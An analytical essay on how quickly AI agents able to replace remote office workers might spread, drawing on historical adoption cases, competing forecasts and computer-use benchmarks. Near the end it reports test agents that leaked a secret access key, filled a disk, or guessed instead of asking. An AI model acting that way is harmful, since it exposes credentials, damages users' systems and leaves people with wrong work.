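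AT&T eventually developed a standard procedure for converting an exchange. Most cities that switched by 1940 were small enough to convert all at once, so callers spoke to an operator one day and dialed the next. Large cities converted one exchange at a time. AT&T's engineers had expected conversion to reduce the number of operators needed by 70% to 80%. Feigenbaum and Gross describe the actual fall in a typical smaller city as nearly 50%, but their estimate is in logarithms and converts to about 36%. The number of clerks, mechanics, electrical engineers and managers rose.

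The national change was still gradual. Time's *Business* column reported 1,496,000 automatic telephones at the end of 1925, when AT&T's system had 12,720,000 telephones. If all the automatic telephones were AT&T's, they made up just under 12% of its system. The automatic share reached 32% by 1930 and 60% by 1940. A yearbook article reproduced as *1951 telephone industry* (2012) puts it at just over 77% in 1951. Going from 10% to 90% therefore took more than 26 years.

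Feigenbaum and Gross attribute this second delay mainly to the small size of many exchanges, so redesign does not explain most of it. An exchange with 45,000 subscribers has to be ready for about a billion possible connections, and one with 4,500 for about ten million. Small exchanges were therefore much less complex, and small towns gained little from automatic equipment. By 1940, 98% of the 50 largest cities in the sample had converted at least partly, compared with 7% of those outside the largest 500. The Depression and wartime copper shortages also interrupted the work, but neither lasted long enough to account for the delay.

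AT&T had reasons to invest in automatic switching even though it was a regulated monopoly. Regulators let it earn a return on its equipment, and it badly needed to reduce its reliance on operators. State-owned services in other countries were just as slow. Britain opened its first automatic exchange in 1912 and closed its last manual one in 1976, and Australia's changeover lasted from 1912 to 1991.

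### Remote work in 2020

Remote work spread much faster. The economists Jose Maria Barrero, Nicholas Bloom and Steven Davis estimate that Americans worked about 7% of paid full days at home in 2019, about 60% in May 2020, and 28% by mid-2023. If 28% is close to the lasting level, remote work passed 90% of that level within a few weeks in spring 2020, then rose well above it before falling back.

This was possible because most of the integration work was already done. Many office workers had laptops and home broadband, and their employers had moved email, files and meetings online for other reasons. *Why Working from Home Will Stick* (2021) estimates that the average worker spent only about 15 hours, and a little under $600 on equipment, to make working from home possible.

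The technology had been good enough for remote work years before most employers adopted it. Many managers doubted that people would work properly at home, and a firm that tried it alone had to deal with customers and suppliers who still expected to meet in person. The pandemic forced almost everyone to try it at once, and many found it worked better than they had expected. This is one reason the share stayed at four times its earlier level.

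A large stock of earlier investment can make sudden uptake possible, but it may go unused until something makes people act. Agents can use much of the same investment, since a job done entirely through a laptop is easier to hand to software. No public health order will force firms to use agents, but competition could, probably over years instead of weeks.

### Software that clicks through screens

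Robotic process automation, or RPA, is software that operates other programs through the interfaces people already use. A developer records or writes a sequence of steps, such as opening an email, copying the invoice number, pasting it into the accounting system and pressing "save", and the software repeats them. *Robotic Process Automation* (van der Aalst, Bichler and Heinzl, 2018) describes this as working from the outside in, because the firm leaves its existing systems as they are. RPA is therefore a direct test of whether avoiding the need to build links between programs is enough to make automation spread quickly.

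Software robots, as vendors call them, spread quickly in some companies. Mary Lacity, Leslie Willcocks and Andrew Craig studied the British mobile operator Telefónica O2, which began with a pilot in 2010. By April 2015 it had more than 160 robots handling 400,000 to 500,000 transactions a month, about a third of its back-office total. The company could double the number of robots almost at once when it launched a new product and reduce it again afterwards. O2 was an unusually good candidate, though, because it had huge volumes of simple, identical requests, such as moving a customer's number to a new SIM card. The project had also succeeded, and the company was happy to have researchers describe it.

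US government figures give a better idea of ordinary use. The General Services Administration, which ran a network of federal agencies using RPA, counted 219 automations in the 2019 fiscal year and 460 in 2020. Agencies estimated that the 460 freed about 848,000 hours of work a year. That equals the working time of roughly 470 full-time employees, or 0.02% of a civilian workforce of about two million. Even if only a tenth of federal work was suitable for RPA, the automations handled only about 0.2% of that work. The programs were young and growing fast, but they had so far automated very little of the work that clerks did.

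RPA avoided one kind of integration work and left most of the others. Someone still had to find out how clerks did the job and write down every step, including the unwritten rules for exceptions, which could differ between clerks. The scripts were also fragile. If a software update moved a button or a supplier changed its invoice layout, the robot could stop or enter the wrong data until someone repaired it. IT departments, which had to keep the underlying systems secure, were often wary of robots that other departments had built.

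The returns also fell as a project went on. Van der Aalst and his coauthors observe that a few types of case make up most of an organization's work, and many rarer types make up the rest. RPA makes it worthwhile to automate some cases that are too rare to justify conventional software, but each still needs its own script. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a script takes 200 hours to build and 40 hours a year to maintain. If it replaces 1,000 hours of clerical work a year, it breaks even in about two and a half months. If it replaces 100 hours, it takes more than three years, and if it replaces 50, it takes twenty. Firms start with the tasks where scripts break even fastest, so a project can save a lot of time in its first year and add little to those savings afterward.

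An agent that can work out the steps itself would remove much of the cost of writing scripts, which made the long tail unprofitable. The RPA record is therefore weak evidence that capable agents will stall in the same way, but much stronger evidence that access to a screen solves only a small part of the problem.

### Office workers abroad

Offshoring tests the opposite combination. From the 1990s, companies in rich countries handed accounting, customer service and programming to staff in countries such as India. These workers could read an unclear email, ask questions and learn from mistakes. Many logged in to the client's own systems and used the same screens as the people they replaced. Apart from working remotely, they were close to the drop-in agents described in the sudden forecast.

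India's exports of software and business services grew fast, but over many years. Nasscom, the country's software trade association, puts them at about $6 billion in the year to March 2001, $40 billion in 2008 and $108 billion in 2016. They grew about 30% a year in the first period and 13% in the second. If they had stopped growing in 2016, they would have gone from 10% to 90% of their final level in about twelve years. They kept growing, so the actual time is longer.

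Offshoring also remained far below what seemed technically possible. In *How Many US Jobs Might Be Offshorable?*, the economist Alan Blinder estimated that 22% to 29% of American jobs, or about 30 to 40 million, could move abroad within a decade or two. By 2019 India's entire industry employed about four million people, including those who served customers in India and in countries other than the United States. India was not the only destination, and Blinder did not forecast how many jobs would move. Still, the difference is so large that most of the work he considered suitable must have stayed where it was.

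Part of the reason was the handover. Typically, the vendor's staff sat with the client's employees, wrote down how they worked, did the job under supervision, and only then took over. For an established process, this commonly took several months. It was also expensive. Jens Dibbern, Jessica Winkler and Armin Heinzl (2008) studied six software projects that a large German financial company had moved to India. The company had extra costs for specifying what it wanted, transferring knowledge, checking the work and coordinating the two sides. These costs were substantially higher in projects that depended on knowledge of the company's own processes and systems than in projects that needed mainly general skills. Six projects in one company are a small sample, but the result is unsurprising, since even a skilled programmer has to be told why the billing system treats one group of customers differently.

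The finding is relevant to drop-in agents because it concerns people who were generally capable. If a capable human needed months to learn how a firm worked, a capable agent may need a similar amount of time, unless it can learn faster from the firm's documents and past transactions. Some of offshoring's other limits apply much less to agents. Vendors had to recruit and train each additional employee, wages rose as demand grew, and time differences delayed answers to simple questions.

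### The cases compared

The cases give some support to the idea that technologies spread faster when users have less to change. Hybrid corn and remote work needed little new effort from users and spread fastest. But the relationship is loose. Offshoring left most screens and procedures in place and was still gradual, tractors may have spread slowly because horses were cheaper for many farms, and AT&T's slow finish had more to do with small towns than with redesign. The six cases differ in too many ways to show how much each obstacle slowed adoption.

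RPA and offshoring are also weaker evidence against the sudden forecast when considered together than separately. A firm could copy an RPA robot in minutes, but the robot had no judgment. Offshore staff had judgment, but vendors had to hire and train them one by one. No earlier technology combined judgment with fast copying, so neither record rules out sudden uptake of agents that do.

| Case | Redesign needed from users | 10–90% time | Main brake |
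|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid corn | Very little | 4–12 years within an area | Waiting for local seed, then the size of the gain |
| Tractors | Replacing horses and changing how farm labor was used | Not established; most of the rise came between 1920 and 1960 | Machine quality and low wages |
| Telephone exchanges | Equipment, numbering, billing, staffing and callers' habits | More than 26 years | Redesign at first, then small gains in small towns |
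| Remote work | Little by 2020 | Weeks, relative to the 2023 level | Managers' doubts and the need for others to switch too |
| RPA | Written rules for each task and its exceptions | Unknown | Cost of building and repairing each script |
| Offshoring | Handover, checking and coordination | More than 12 years for India's exports | Firm-specific knowledge and the supply of trained staff |

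## Why might agents that can replace a remote worker spread suddenly?

An agent that had the judgment of an offshore clerk and could be copied as easily as software would have no close precedent. The case that it would spread suddenly therefore rests more on argument than on history, and the best-known version of that argument is one paragraph long.

### The sonic boom

Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, wrote that paragraph in 2024 at the end of a passage on how chatbots could become coworkers. He thought models were already intelligent enough to do a good part of many people's jobs but had three limitations. They had no information about the company, like a clever recruit five minutes after arriving. They could stay coherent for only a few hundred tokens (fragments of words), which he equated with a few minutes of human work, while a project lasting months would take millions. They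 also could not use a computer as a person does. He expected developers to fix all three by about 2027.

His argument about speed has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Systems weaker than a drop-in agent need a great deal of integration work before they produce much value.
2. A drop-in agent needs very little.
3. Developers will build the drop-in agent before firms have finished integrating the weaker systems.
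4. The economic value of AI may therefore jump when the drop-in agent arrives.

Aschenbrenner calls this a "sonic boom" effect. An aircraft that flies faster than sound outruns its own noise, so people on the ground hear almost nothing until the boom. He says only that the effect "might" happen.

An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on the premises. Suppose a firm has twenty office processes of equal size and can spare 1,200 hours a year for integration work. Each process takes 600 hours to prepare for today's agents, so the firm converts two a year. Then a drop-in agent goes on sale.

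| When the drop-in agent arrives | Preparation it needs per process | When uptake reaches 90% | 10–90% time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | – | After 9 years | 8 years |
| After 3 years | 60 hours | After 3.6 years | 2.6 years |
| After 3 years | 300 hours | After 6 years | 5 years |
| After 8 years | 60 hours | After 8.1 years | 7.1 years |

Uptake is sudden only in the second row. If the agent needs half as much preparation as its predecessors, instead of a tenth, the firm converts its processes faster but not suddenly. If the agent arrives after eight years, the firm has already converted sixteen of its twenty processes, so only four remain.

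The example covers one firm, but a drop-in agent could also bring different firms' switching dates closer together, because its developer would offer it to every firm at once. Local corn breeders and regional power companies could not reach every customer at once.

### Gaps shaped like people

Agents that fall short of replacing a remote worker might produce little value even when they are very capable. In *Useful Outsourcing Is Hard*, the essayist Gwern Branwen explains that firms arranged their work around the only general intelligence they could get, which was human. A company with large gaps that only a language model could fill would have failed long ago. Surviving companies have gaps that people can fill, and each job mixes reading, remembering, asking and deciding. If an agent can do most of a job, someone still has to do the rest and pass work back and forth. The agent can look almost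 useless to an employee until it can do the whole job, and then it can replace that employee.

Gwern gives an example involving 2024 models. Gwern had written a short essay on why cats bite people who are petting them, and valued it at about $100. Comments from several models added less than 5% of that value. But Gwern thought two of the models could probably have written the essay from a one-sentence idea, with access to Gwern's notes, style and website files. At ten ideas a month, that service would have been worth $1,000, compared with the roughly $50 Gwern was spending on AI.

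The example supports the premise that weaker systems need a lot of integration work. It gives less support to the conclusion, because Gwern could in principle have had most of the gain by rebuilding the workflow around existing models. Gwern could also have waited for a model whose unedited drafts were better than Gwern's own. The sonic boom argument assumes that most firms will end up doing the latter, because models that good will arrive before the firms have finished rebuilding their workflows.

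### Agents as new hires

Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, argues that firms use AI models so little because the models lack abilities that jobs require. People who believe that models are already good enough often say instead that technologies take a long time to spread, an explanation Patel calls "cope", slang for a comforting excuse. Firms hire people constantly, he argues, even though they struggle to tell good candidates from bad ones and every recruit has to learn the business. An agent with human-level ability could read a company's messages and files in minutes, pick up what other copies had learned, and come from a model the firm had already vetted, so firms should find it easier to take on than a person.

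He quotes Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, who makes the same point about skilled and entrepreneurial immigrants. They join an economy "immediately", and Byrnes expects artificial general intelligence (AGI) to do whatever they do. In *Four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future AI*, Byrnes defines AGI as a system that can do what ambitious adults do, including founding companies and learning new skills. Such a system would be much stronger than current agents, and Byrnes says that it does not yet exist.

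If agents could run companies, they could spread before existing firms reorganized, just as immigrants whom no firm will hire can start their own businesses. Similarly, new cotton mills in North Carolina opened with electric power while many old ones kept their steam engines. A person would still have to own the company and be legally responsible for it, but one person might fill that role for a large amount of work.

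Patel thinks the missing ability is learning on the job. He describes a biologist who looks at slides and decides whether a dot is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. An AI researcher told her that developers could easily train a model to do this. Patel replies that it wouldn't be worth building a training program for one laboratory's way of preparing slides, and then another for the next small task. The biologist is valuable because she learns such things as she goes. In December 2025, AI companies' revenue was tiny relative to knowledge workers' wages, which Patel took as a sign of how much was missing. That revenue has grown quickly since.

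The comparison with hiring is limited because most recruits fill a job that someone else has just left, with a login, a manager and a list of duties already in place. If agents filled only such vacancies, they would spread gradually. Suppose one in five of a firm's remaining clerks leaves each year and an agent takes over each leaver's work. Agents' share of the work would then take almost ten years to rise from 10% to 90%, or slightly more than three years if half the remaining clerks left each year. For agents to spread suddenly, firms would have to dismiss staff quickly or give agents a great deal of work that nobody was employed to do. Firms might well do either, but their ordinary hiring is not evidence that they would.

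Copying also has a disadvantage that Patel leaves out. A flaw in a model can appear in every copy a firm deploys, so a careful finance director would test an agent longer than a new clerk. But one long test could cover all the copies, so the extra testing is more likely to delay the start of adoption than to make it more gradual.

In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026), Patel put the comparison with hiring to Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei answered that diffusion delays are real and not just a sign of weak models. For example, he said, an individual developer can start using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, with very little effort. But large companies adopt it many months later than start-ups do, because lawyers and security staff must approve it and someone has to set up access for everyone. Amodei expects AI to spread much faster than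 any earlier technology, but not instantly.

Amodei has a commercial reason to describe adoption as fast, which makes his account of the delays more credible than his forecast. The delays he describes are real but short. If the slowest large companies started two years after the start-ups and then moved quickly, adoption across the economy could still be sudden. But programming is a favorable case, because developers can test code before anyone relies on it and are used to installing new tools.

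### The normal-technology position

Narayanan and Kapoor think the idea of a drop-in agent is wrong. Their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, argues that each stage between invention and wide use has its own speed limit, and Narayanan's slides list the main ones.

| Stage | What limits its speed |
|---|---|
| Inventing methods | Researchers crowd into the same ideas |
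| Building products | A model that can do a task may not do it reliably |
| Early adoption | Users have to learn, and mistakes can be dangerous |
| Adaptation | Organizations, laws and norms have to change |

These limits can reinforce one another. Narayanan argues that AI has learned what it can from the internet and must now learn by doing. But firms won't give an unreliable system real work where errors have serious consequences, so the system gains experience slowly and stays unreliable for longer. His example is self-driving cars, which took decades to develop.

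This objection to the sonic boom goes deeper than the general point that organizations change slowly. Aschenbrenner treats capability and integration as separate processes, one of which can outpace the other. But if agents can learn a job only by doing it in real firms, capability cannot get far ahead of integration, because each improvement depends on earlier deployment. Nobody could then release a finished drop-in agent into an economy that had hardly used its predecessors.

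The strength of the objection depends on how well developers can imitate a workplace. They already train AI models in artificial environments to use web browsers and build financial models in Excel. Patel doubts that this can teach the knowledge specific to each company. Amodei expects training on a broad range of tasks to produce general skill, as training on a broad range of text did. He also says that models already adapt well to material provided within a single session. If he is right, an agent could learn most of a job during training and the rest from a firm's files.

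In their May 2025 newsletter essay *AGI is not a milestone*, Kapoor and Narayanan say they are "extremely skeptical" that drop-in agents will let firms skip careful evaluation and integration. They also deny that any level of capability will bring sudden effects, partly because useful products may arrive at very different times in different sectors. For example, whether an AI can outperform a medical researcher depends partly on whether society lets it run large experiments on people, which they don't expect however capable the system is.

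Many of the limits therefore lie outside the AI system, and *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* concludes that better technical design cannot remove them. The guide gives the example of air traffic control, which still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the drawbacks of delaying an upgrade are obvious.

Agents might spread suddenly because they could do some of the integration work themselves. Gwern expects that one of the first jobs people would give a sufficiently capable model is to reorganize their workflows around it. Agents could write down procedures, clean up supplier records and replace old software, but they could not give themselves legal permission or make a manager trust them. The normal-technology position is therefore stronger where the obstacle is law, responsibility or conflict between people than where it is a backlog of tedious work.

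Slow uptake before a drop-in agent exists fits both the gradual forecast and the sonic boom, because Aschenbrenner also expects weaker systems to spread slowly. It can confirm the first premise without showing how quickly a drop-in agent would spread. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critique of the 2025 essay, makes a similar point about AI in general. It accepts that the effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI like earlier technologies.

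Narayanan said he would significantly revise his view if a fairly general-purpose personal assistant worked "out of the box" in 2025–26, according to a comment on *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*. This test is useful because it covers the need for integration as well as ability, but it is hard to score because people can disagree about how many permissions a user may grant before a product no longer works "out of the box".

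### What changed by November 2026

In November 2026, Narayanan, Kapoor and Rishi Bommasani announced a research organization called the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab. Kapoor and colleagues still expect organizations to determine how quickly AI has effects. They use the term "technological determinism" for the belief that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, will remove the limits organizations impose. They are just as critical of people who treat today's institutions as fixed and want AI to fit around them.

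The largest change concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. The 2025 guide did not treat it as central, because its authors thought obstacles outside the technology would remain. They acknowledged in a footnote that their thesis was more likely to be wrong if developers achieved it, and the May 2025 essay had already called for early warning systems. By November 2026, measuring progress toward it was the first of the group's four research directions. The first results were negative, with expert reviewers rejecting the research papers that leading agents had written. The group also sees a growing gap between tasks with easily checked answers and open-ended ones.

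Kapoor and his coauthors point out bottlenecks and also want to remove them. In their example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years, so they ask whether computer simulation or different regulation could make testing faster. Their forecast is therefore partly conditional, because AI's effects will arrive sooner if reformers loosen such limits.

The change is mostly in emphasis, since the 2025 essay already compared AI with electricity and called such technologies transformative. But the 2025 essay predicted that the effects would take decades, while the four theses that open the new announcement give no number of years. Someone could accept all four and expect uptake to take eight years, which is neither gradual nor sudden.

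### One missing ability or many

Aschenbrenner's sonic boom argument depends on an unstated fourth premise, that the abilities a drop-in agent needs will arrive close together. So far they have not. Microsoft's invoice agent can already use software through its screens as a person does, but it cannot match invoices to purchase orders. In late 2025, Patel still regarded learning on the job as unsolved. Amodei, who is far more optimistic about the pace of progress than Kapoor and Narayanan, also separates tasks that a computer can check from those it can't, and is less certain about the latter.

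In *The term AGI is almost useless*, AI policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) asks people who predict a sudden change to specify what will trigger it. She offers several candidates, including AI as adaptable as a human. That is close to the drop-in agent, but adaptability comes in degrees. An agent might learn one company's filing system in an hour and still fail to notice that two managers have given it conflicting instructions.

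Uneven progress can still produce a sudden change within a single job. Patel says a worker does about a hundred things a day that need judgment. If an agent gets each one right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it completes 37% of days without a mistake. At 99.9%, it completes 90% of days without one. A benchmark score would rise by less than one percentage point, but a manager might stop checking every item. People make mistakes too, but a good employee notices many of them in time, so an agent's ability to catch its own errors matters as much as how often it makes them.

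Whether agents spread suddenly across the whole economy depends mainly on whether the last ability they lack is the same in most jobs. If agents can't yet replace accountants, recruiters and claims handlers only because they can't learn on the job, one advance could make them usable in all three occupations within months. If accountants need reliable arithmetic, recruiters need protection from discrimination claims and claims handlers need a regulator's approval, the occupations will change at different times, and national uptake could be gradual.

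Patel thinks that agents lack one general ability, learning on the job, which favors a sudden change, but he expects that ability to improve gradually. He expects AI companies to release early versions soon and thinks that human-level learning on the job may take another five to ten years. On that view, each year's agents would need somewhat less preparation than the previous year's, and the need for integration work would not end suddenly.

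### Integration that builds up

If progress toward a drop-in agent is slow, firms would have time to integrate the weaker systems that come before it. Some AI companies are helping them do this. The 2025 guide describes OpenAI engineers who work with customers such as the tractor maker John Deere to fit models into their operations. Where a supplier can reuse that work, the weaker systems will be worth more by the time a drop-in agent appears, so the jump from them to the drop-in agent will be smaller.

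Integration work done for weaker agents leaves a smaller jump to make when better ones arrive, but it could also make that jump faster. Clean supplier records, written rules for exceptions and a tested way of granting permissions are useful to any agent. A firm that has prepared them for a weak system can hand over more work as soon as a better one goes on sale, much as offices could send their staff home in 2020 because they already had laptops and online files.

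Some integration work will lose its value as agents improve. A firm might divide invoice processing into thirty small steps because its current agent loses track of longer tasks, then find that a better agent works best when given the whole job. Patel similarly points out that the training developers pay for in particular office programs would be unnecessary if models could soon learn such programs by themselves. Firms that foresee this may delay integration until better agents arrive, which would leave more work for a drop-in agent to take over.

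### Work that is hard to hand to anyone

Gwern suggests that people who cannot find a use for AI ask whether they could hand the task to an intelligent human who worked for free, remembered nothing about them, and communicated only by email. If explaining the task and checking the result would take longer than doing it, a lack of machine intelligence isn't the obstacle. Some companies that supply remote executive assistants make customers complete forms and a short course first, because delegating is a skill that many people lack.

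The test casts doubt on the premise that a drop-in agent needs little preparation. Much office work depends on things the worker has never explained to anybody, and some of it depends on things colleagues don't want explained. Gwern notes that if an employee's career depends on nobody reading a set of data, it makes no difference whether a person or an AI is supposed to read it. Gwern expects important technologies to spread as a "colonization wave", in which new organizations slowly replace old ones that could not adapt. If this took decades, uptake would be gradual, even though Gwern also expects individual workers to lose their jobs suddenly.

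The test is harder than the one a drop-in agent would face. By definition, the agent has access to the company's systems and goes through an induction, while Gwern's helper has neither. The accounts clerk's job fails the test because a stranger reached by email could not see the ledger, yet the firm fills that job whenever a clerk leaves. A firm that employs ten people to do similar work has already shown that it can hand the work over after some weeks of training.

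A sudden spread is therefore most plausible in jobs that firms already fill repeatedly, and least plausible in work that managers or owners have never managed to delegate. Even among the jobs that firms fill repeatedly, companies moved abroad only part of the work they might have, so a firm may not hand a job to someone new just because people can learn it.

### Which premises are empirical

The premise that a drop-in agent needs little preparation is true by definition, because an agent that needed more would not be one. The empirical question is whether anyone can build such an agent and whether firms would let it start work. Patel's inference from slow uptake to missing ability also depends on an empirical premise, namely that firms would take on capable agents as readily as they take on people. Evidence could bear on each of the following:

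| Premise | Status | Evidence that would bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker agents need much integration work | Empirical | Hours that firms spend preparing each use |
| A drop-in agent is possible | Empirical | Time an agent needs before it can work unsupervised, compared with a new employee |
| Capability advances faster than integration | Empirical, and may differ by occupation | How much suitable work weaker agents already do when a much better one arrives |
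| Most jobs lack the same final ability | Empirical | Whether agents become usable in many occupations at about the same time |
| Firms would accept capable agents as readily as people | Partly empirical, partly a matter of law and choice | Delays at firms where an agent has already passed tests on the firm's own work |
| More remote work would produce much more value | Empirical | Output in businesses where agents have taken over a large share of the work |

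## What integration work is left when agents can use software made for people?

Agents can now operate most office software through the screen, so firms no longer need to build a link between programs for every task. For the sonic boom argument to hold, a drop-in agent would also have to find a firm's data, learn its unwritten rules and get permission to act, and someone would have to take responsibility for its mistakes.

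### How an agent uses a computer

A computer-using agent works in a loop. It receives a goal and an image of the screen or the text of a web page. The AI model outputs an action, such as clicking at a certain point, typing a word or running a command. Software carries out the action and returns a new image, and the cycle repeats. The loop ends when the model marks the task as finished or the agent reaches its step limit.

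*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark by the research group XLANG Lab and its collaborators, shows how long this can take. In one task, the agent has to submit an expense claim. It must read the company's instructions, operate an old reimbursement website, find the right amount in messy receipts, and trace the purchases through an email account and a bank account. It must also take the employee's details from an earlier claim. A new email changes the task partway through, and the agent can resolve one inconsistency only by asking the employee. Across the benchmark, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 actions per task.

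Agents don't always work through the screen even when they can. In the same tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort writing code, handling files and using program connections, while Claude Opus 4.7 split its effort about equally between those methods and the screen. Code is often quicker, but GPT-5.5 did worse when a rule appeared only on the pages a human user would see.

### Short tasks and long ones

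On short tasks, agents now score higher than people. OSWorld-Verified has 369 tasks on a real desktop, such as editing a spreadsheet or changing a setting, and a typical one takes a person about two minutes. In August 2026, Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results, listed Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% and the leading system at 90.2%. The human baseline is 72.4%, according to gentic.news.

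The comparison is loose because the human baseline comes from students who had not practiced on the software and who attempted the original tasks, before developers fixed more than 300 bugs in them. The scores show that agents can operate a desktop, but not that they do it better than an experienced clerk.

The successor, OSWorld 2.0, has 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. The researchers use this time as the human comparison instead of a success rate, though two people worked through each task to confirm that it was possible. Each task has about 27 checkpoints. The partial score is the average share of checkpoints an agent reaches, and the completion rate is the share of tasks in which it reaches all of them. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, uses the completion rate in its chart. This rate is also the better guide to how much work a firm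 could hand over, since an accounts department will return a claim that has the right amount but the wrong account code.

Steel.dev, a company that sells browser tools for agents, collects the published results. These are some of the main ones as of late November 2026:

| Agent | Partial score | Completion rate | Who ran the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.8% | 20.6% | The benchmark's researchers |
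| Claude Opus 5 | 68.3% | 31.4% | Snorkel AI, which helped create the benchmark |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 66.9% | 32.0% | Meta, its developer |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.6% | Not listed | OpenAI, its developer, on the tasks that need no internet |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 77.9% | 41.7% | Anthropic, its developer, with modified tasks and grading |

The testers used different versions and settings, so small differences between rows mean little. But progress has been fast. The best completion rate rose from about a fifth in June to about a third within five months, or to two fifths if Anthropic's modified test is included. Agents are also finishing tasks sooner. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports about 40 minutes per task in simulations, compared with 75 for the company's previous model.

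Costs are falling too, but because most attempts fail, a completed task costs much more than an attempt. Claude Opus 4.8 cost about $72 per attempt in June and completed 20.6% of tasks, so each completed task cost about $350. Simular, which helped create the benchmark, reports that its own agent cost $15.70 per attempt and completed 28.25% of tasks, which works out to about $56 per completed task. These figures exclude the cost of finding out which attempts succeeded.

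These tests leave out much of the integration work, including getting a company's permission for the agent to start. The researchers put the necessary files, accounts and messages in place beforehand. A simulated user answers the agent's questions and is always available and willing to help. The researchers also built their own email, banking and business websites, partly because live sites change their layouts and block bots. Trained annotators wrote about 90% of the tasks, drawing on tutorials, online discussions and their own work, so few tasks came directly from people who do the job in question.

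### Links, data and know-how

Screen use affects each kind of integration work differently.

| Integration task | Effect of screen use | Work that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Software connectors | Removes most of it | Building links for high-volume work |
| Scattered data | Reduces it | Reaching data that is offline or that people won't share |
| Unwritten knowledge | Reduces it a little | Finding someone who knows, and asking |
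| Handling of exceptions | Reduces it | Deciding who may bend a rule |
| Access rights | Leaves it | Choosing what the agent may see and do |
| Checking results | Leaves it, and can add to it | Judging whether finished work is correct |
| Liability | Leaves it | Settling who pays for a mistake |
| Consent from the other side | Leaves it, and can make it harder | Getting permission from websites and business partners |

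Agents that can use software through the screen most clearly reduce the need for software connectors. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* product page advertises work across websites, desktop apps and internal tools "without APIs", the connections that programmers build between programs. Firms will still want connectors for their busiest processes because connectors are faster and more predictable than screen use. Suppose a connector costs $20,000 to build and saves $1 per transaction compared with using the screen. A firm with 1,000 invoices a month would recover the cost in 20 months, but for a form that staff fill in 200 times a year, it would take 100 years. Screen use therefore matters most for the many small tasks that never justified a connector. Unlike earlier software robots, an agent doesn't need a separate script for each one.

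Scattered data is a harder problem. An agent can read whatever its account can open, including scanned forms that older software couldn't search. But in many factories, some quality reports exist only on paper, and each machine stores its measurements where only its operators can see them. No screen shows all of this data, so even an agent that uses screens well can't see all of it.

The owners of the data may also refuse to share it. Vendors sometimes find it easier to sell a large company a multimillion-dollar system than to get the data the system needs. Chip manufacturers worry about industrial espionage and may keep whole plants off the internet. Two departments may have contradictory security rules. Some employees are too busy to help, and others fear that they will look bad or lose their jobs if they share the data. A more capable agent may make the fear of job loss worse.

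After data is collected, people still have to explain what it means. For example, two identical columns in a factory's records may be copies of one sensor's readings, in which case an analyst can delete one. Or they may come from two sensors whose readings matched because a setting was switched off that day. An agent can reformat both columns in seconds, but if nobody recorded the setting, only someone who knows the machine can say which explanation is right.

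Companies that develop software face similar problems. *Agentic AI in Industry* (Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 practitioners at 12 companies about AI in software development. The interviews followed a flexible set of questions and lasted more than 45 minutes on average. The researchers rated each company from 0, where employees use AI tools on their own initiative, to 5, where agents monitor and repair software by themselves. They based each rating on the most advanced practice that participants reported in regular production use.

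Seven companies were at level 1, where staff use AI assistants that the company provides. Four were at level 2, with agents handling limited tasks such as reviewing code or analyzing faults. One was at level 3, where several agents share work under human direction. The researchers recruited through professional networks, which favored people already interested in AI. Seven of the companies had more than 1,000 employees. The interviews are too few to show how common each level is in industry, but they help explain why companies stop where they do.

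The practitioners described four recurring barriers. Information was scattered across separately maintained sources, or there was more of it than an agent could use at once. Models did poorly with programming languages, tools and terms specific to the company. Their output varied, which made it hard to certify. And confidentiality rules often forced companies to run smaller, less capable models on their own computers.

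Fixing these barriers sometimes created new work. One company built a searchable database of its code and internal documents, then had to keep updating it as the code changed. Another made its agents better at searching across different sources, but staff still had to define what each search should cover. A cloud-hosted version could also search only documents stored in the cloud. This kind of integration work continues for as long as the company uses the agent.

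Some of the information an agent needs isn't in any document. One practitioner thought it unfair to compare agents with developers because "the agents do not have all the information". In the June tests for *OSWorld 2.0*, agents had the most trouble with tasks that depended on facts missing from the instructions, and they tended to guess when they should have asked. OpenAI says Astra fills routine gaps from context and asks when the answer could change the outcome. Screen access also helps a little, because an agent can look up how colleagues handled earlier cases. But past cases don't always show why a decision was made, and the colleague who knows may have left.

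Agents can do much of the work that exceptions create. If a hotel receipt is missing, an agent can search the employee's email, find the charge on the bank statement and write to the hotel for a copy. If the hotel doesn't reply, someone has to decide whether to pay the claim anyway. Many firms have never specified who decides, because employees have always known whom to ask.

### Access, checking and liability

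Working through the screen can make it easier to give an agent too much access. A programmer can limit a connector to reading invoices, but an agent that logs in with a clerk's password can do almost anything the clerk can do. A firm can avoid this by giving the agent its own restricted account, as Microsoft does with its Payables Agent. Someone then has to decide on the restrictions, which takes about as much thought as it would for a connector.

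The restrictions matter because agents can be careless. In one test in *OSWorld 2.0*, an agent uploaded a project to a code-sharing site without noticing that it contained a secret access key. In another, an agent saw that a computer had only about 398 megabytes of storage left, then downloaded 372 megabytes of audio and filled the disk. Newer models do better on the companies' own tests. On computer tasks that OpenAI selected to provoke misbehavior, where a lower score is better, Astra scored 2.4% and its predecessor scored 22.0%. Even so, OpenAI left Astra off by default for large business customers at launch, so an administrator has to allow it.

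Checking agents' work may become the largest part of the integration work that remains. If an agent submits 100 expense claims and matches the 32.0% completion rate in the table, only 32 will be fully correct. The other 68 may look just as finished, so someone has to check all 100. Agents did little of this checking themselves in the June tests. Verification made up about 10% of their activity, and recovering from errors and repairing them made up less than 7%.

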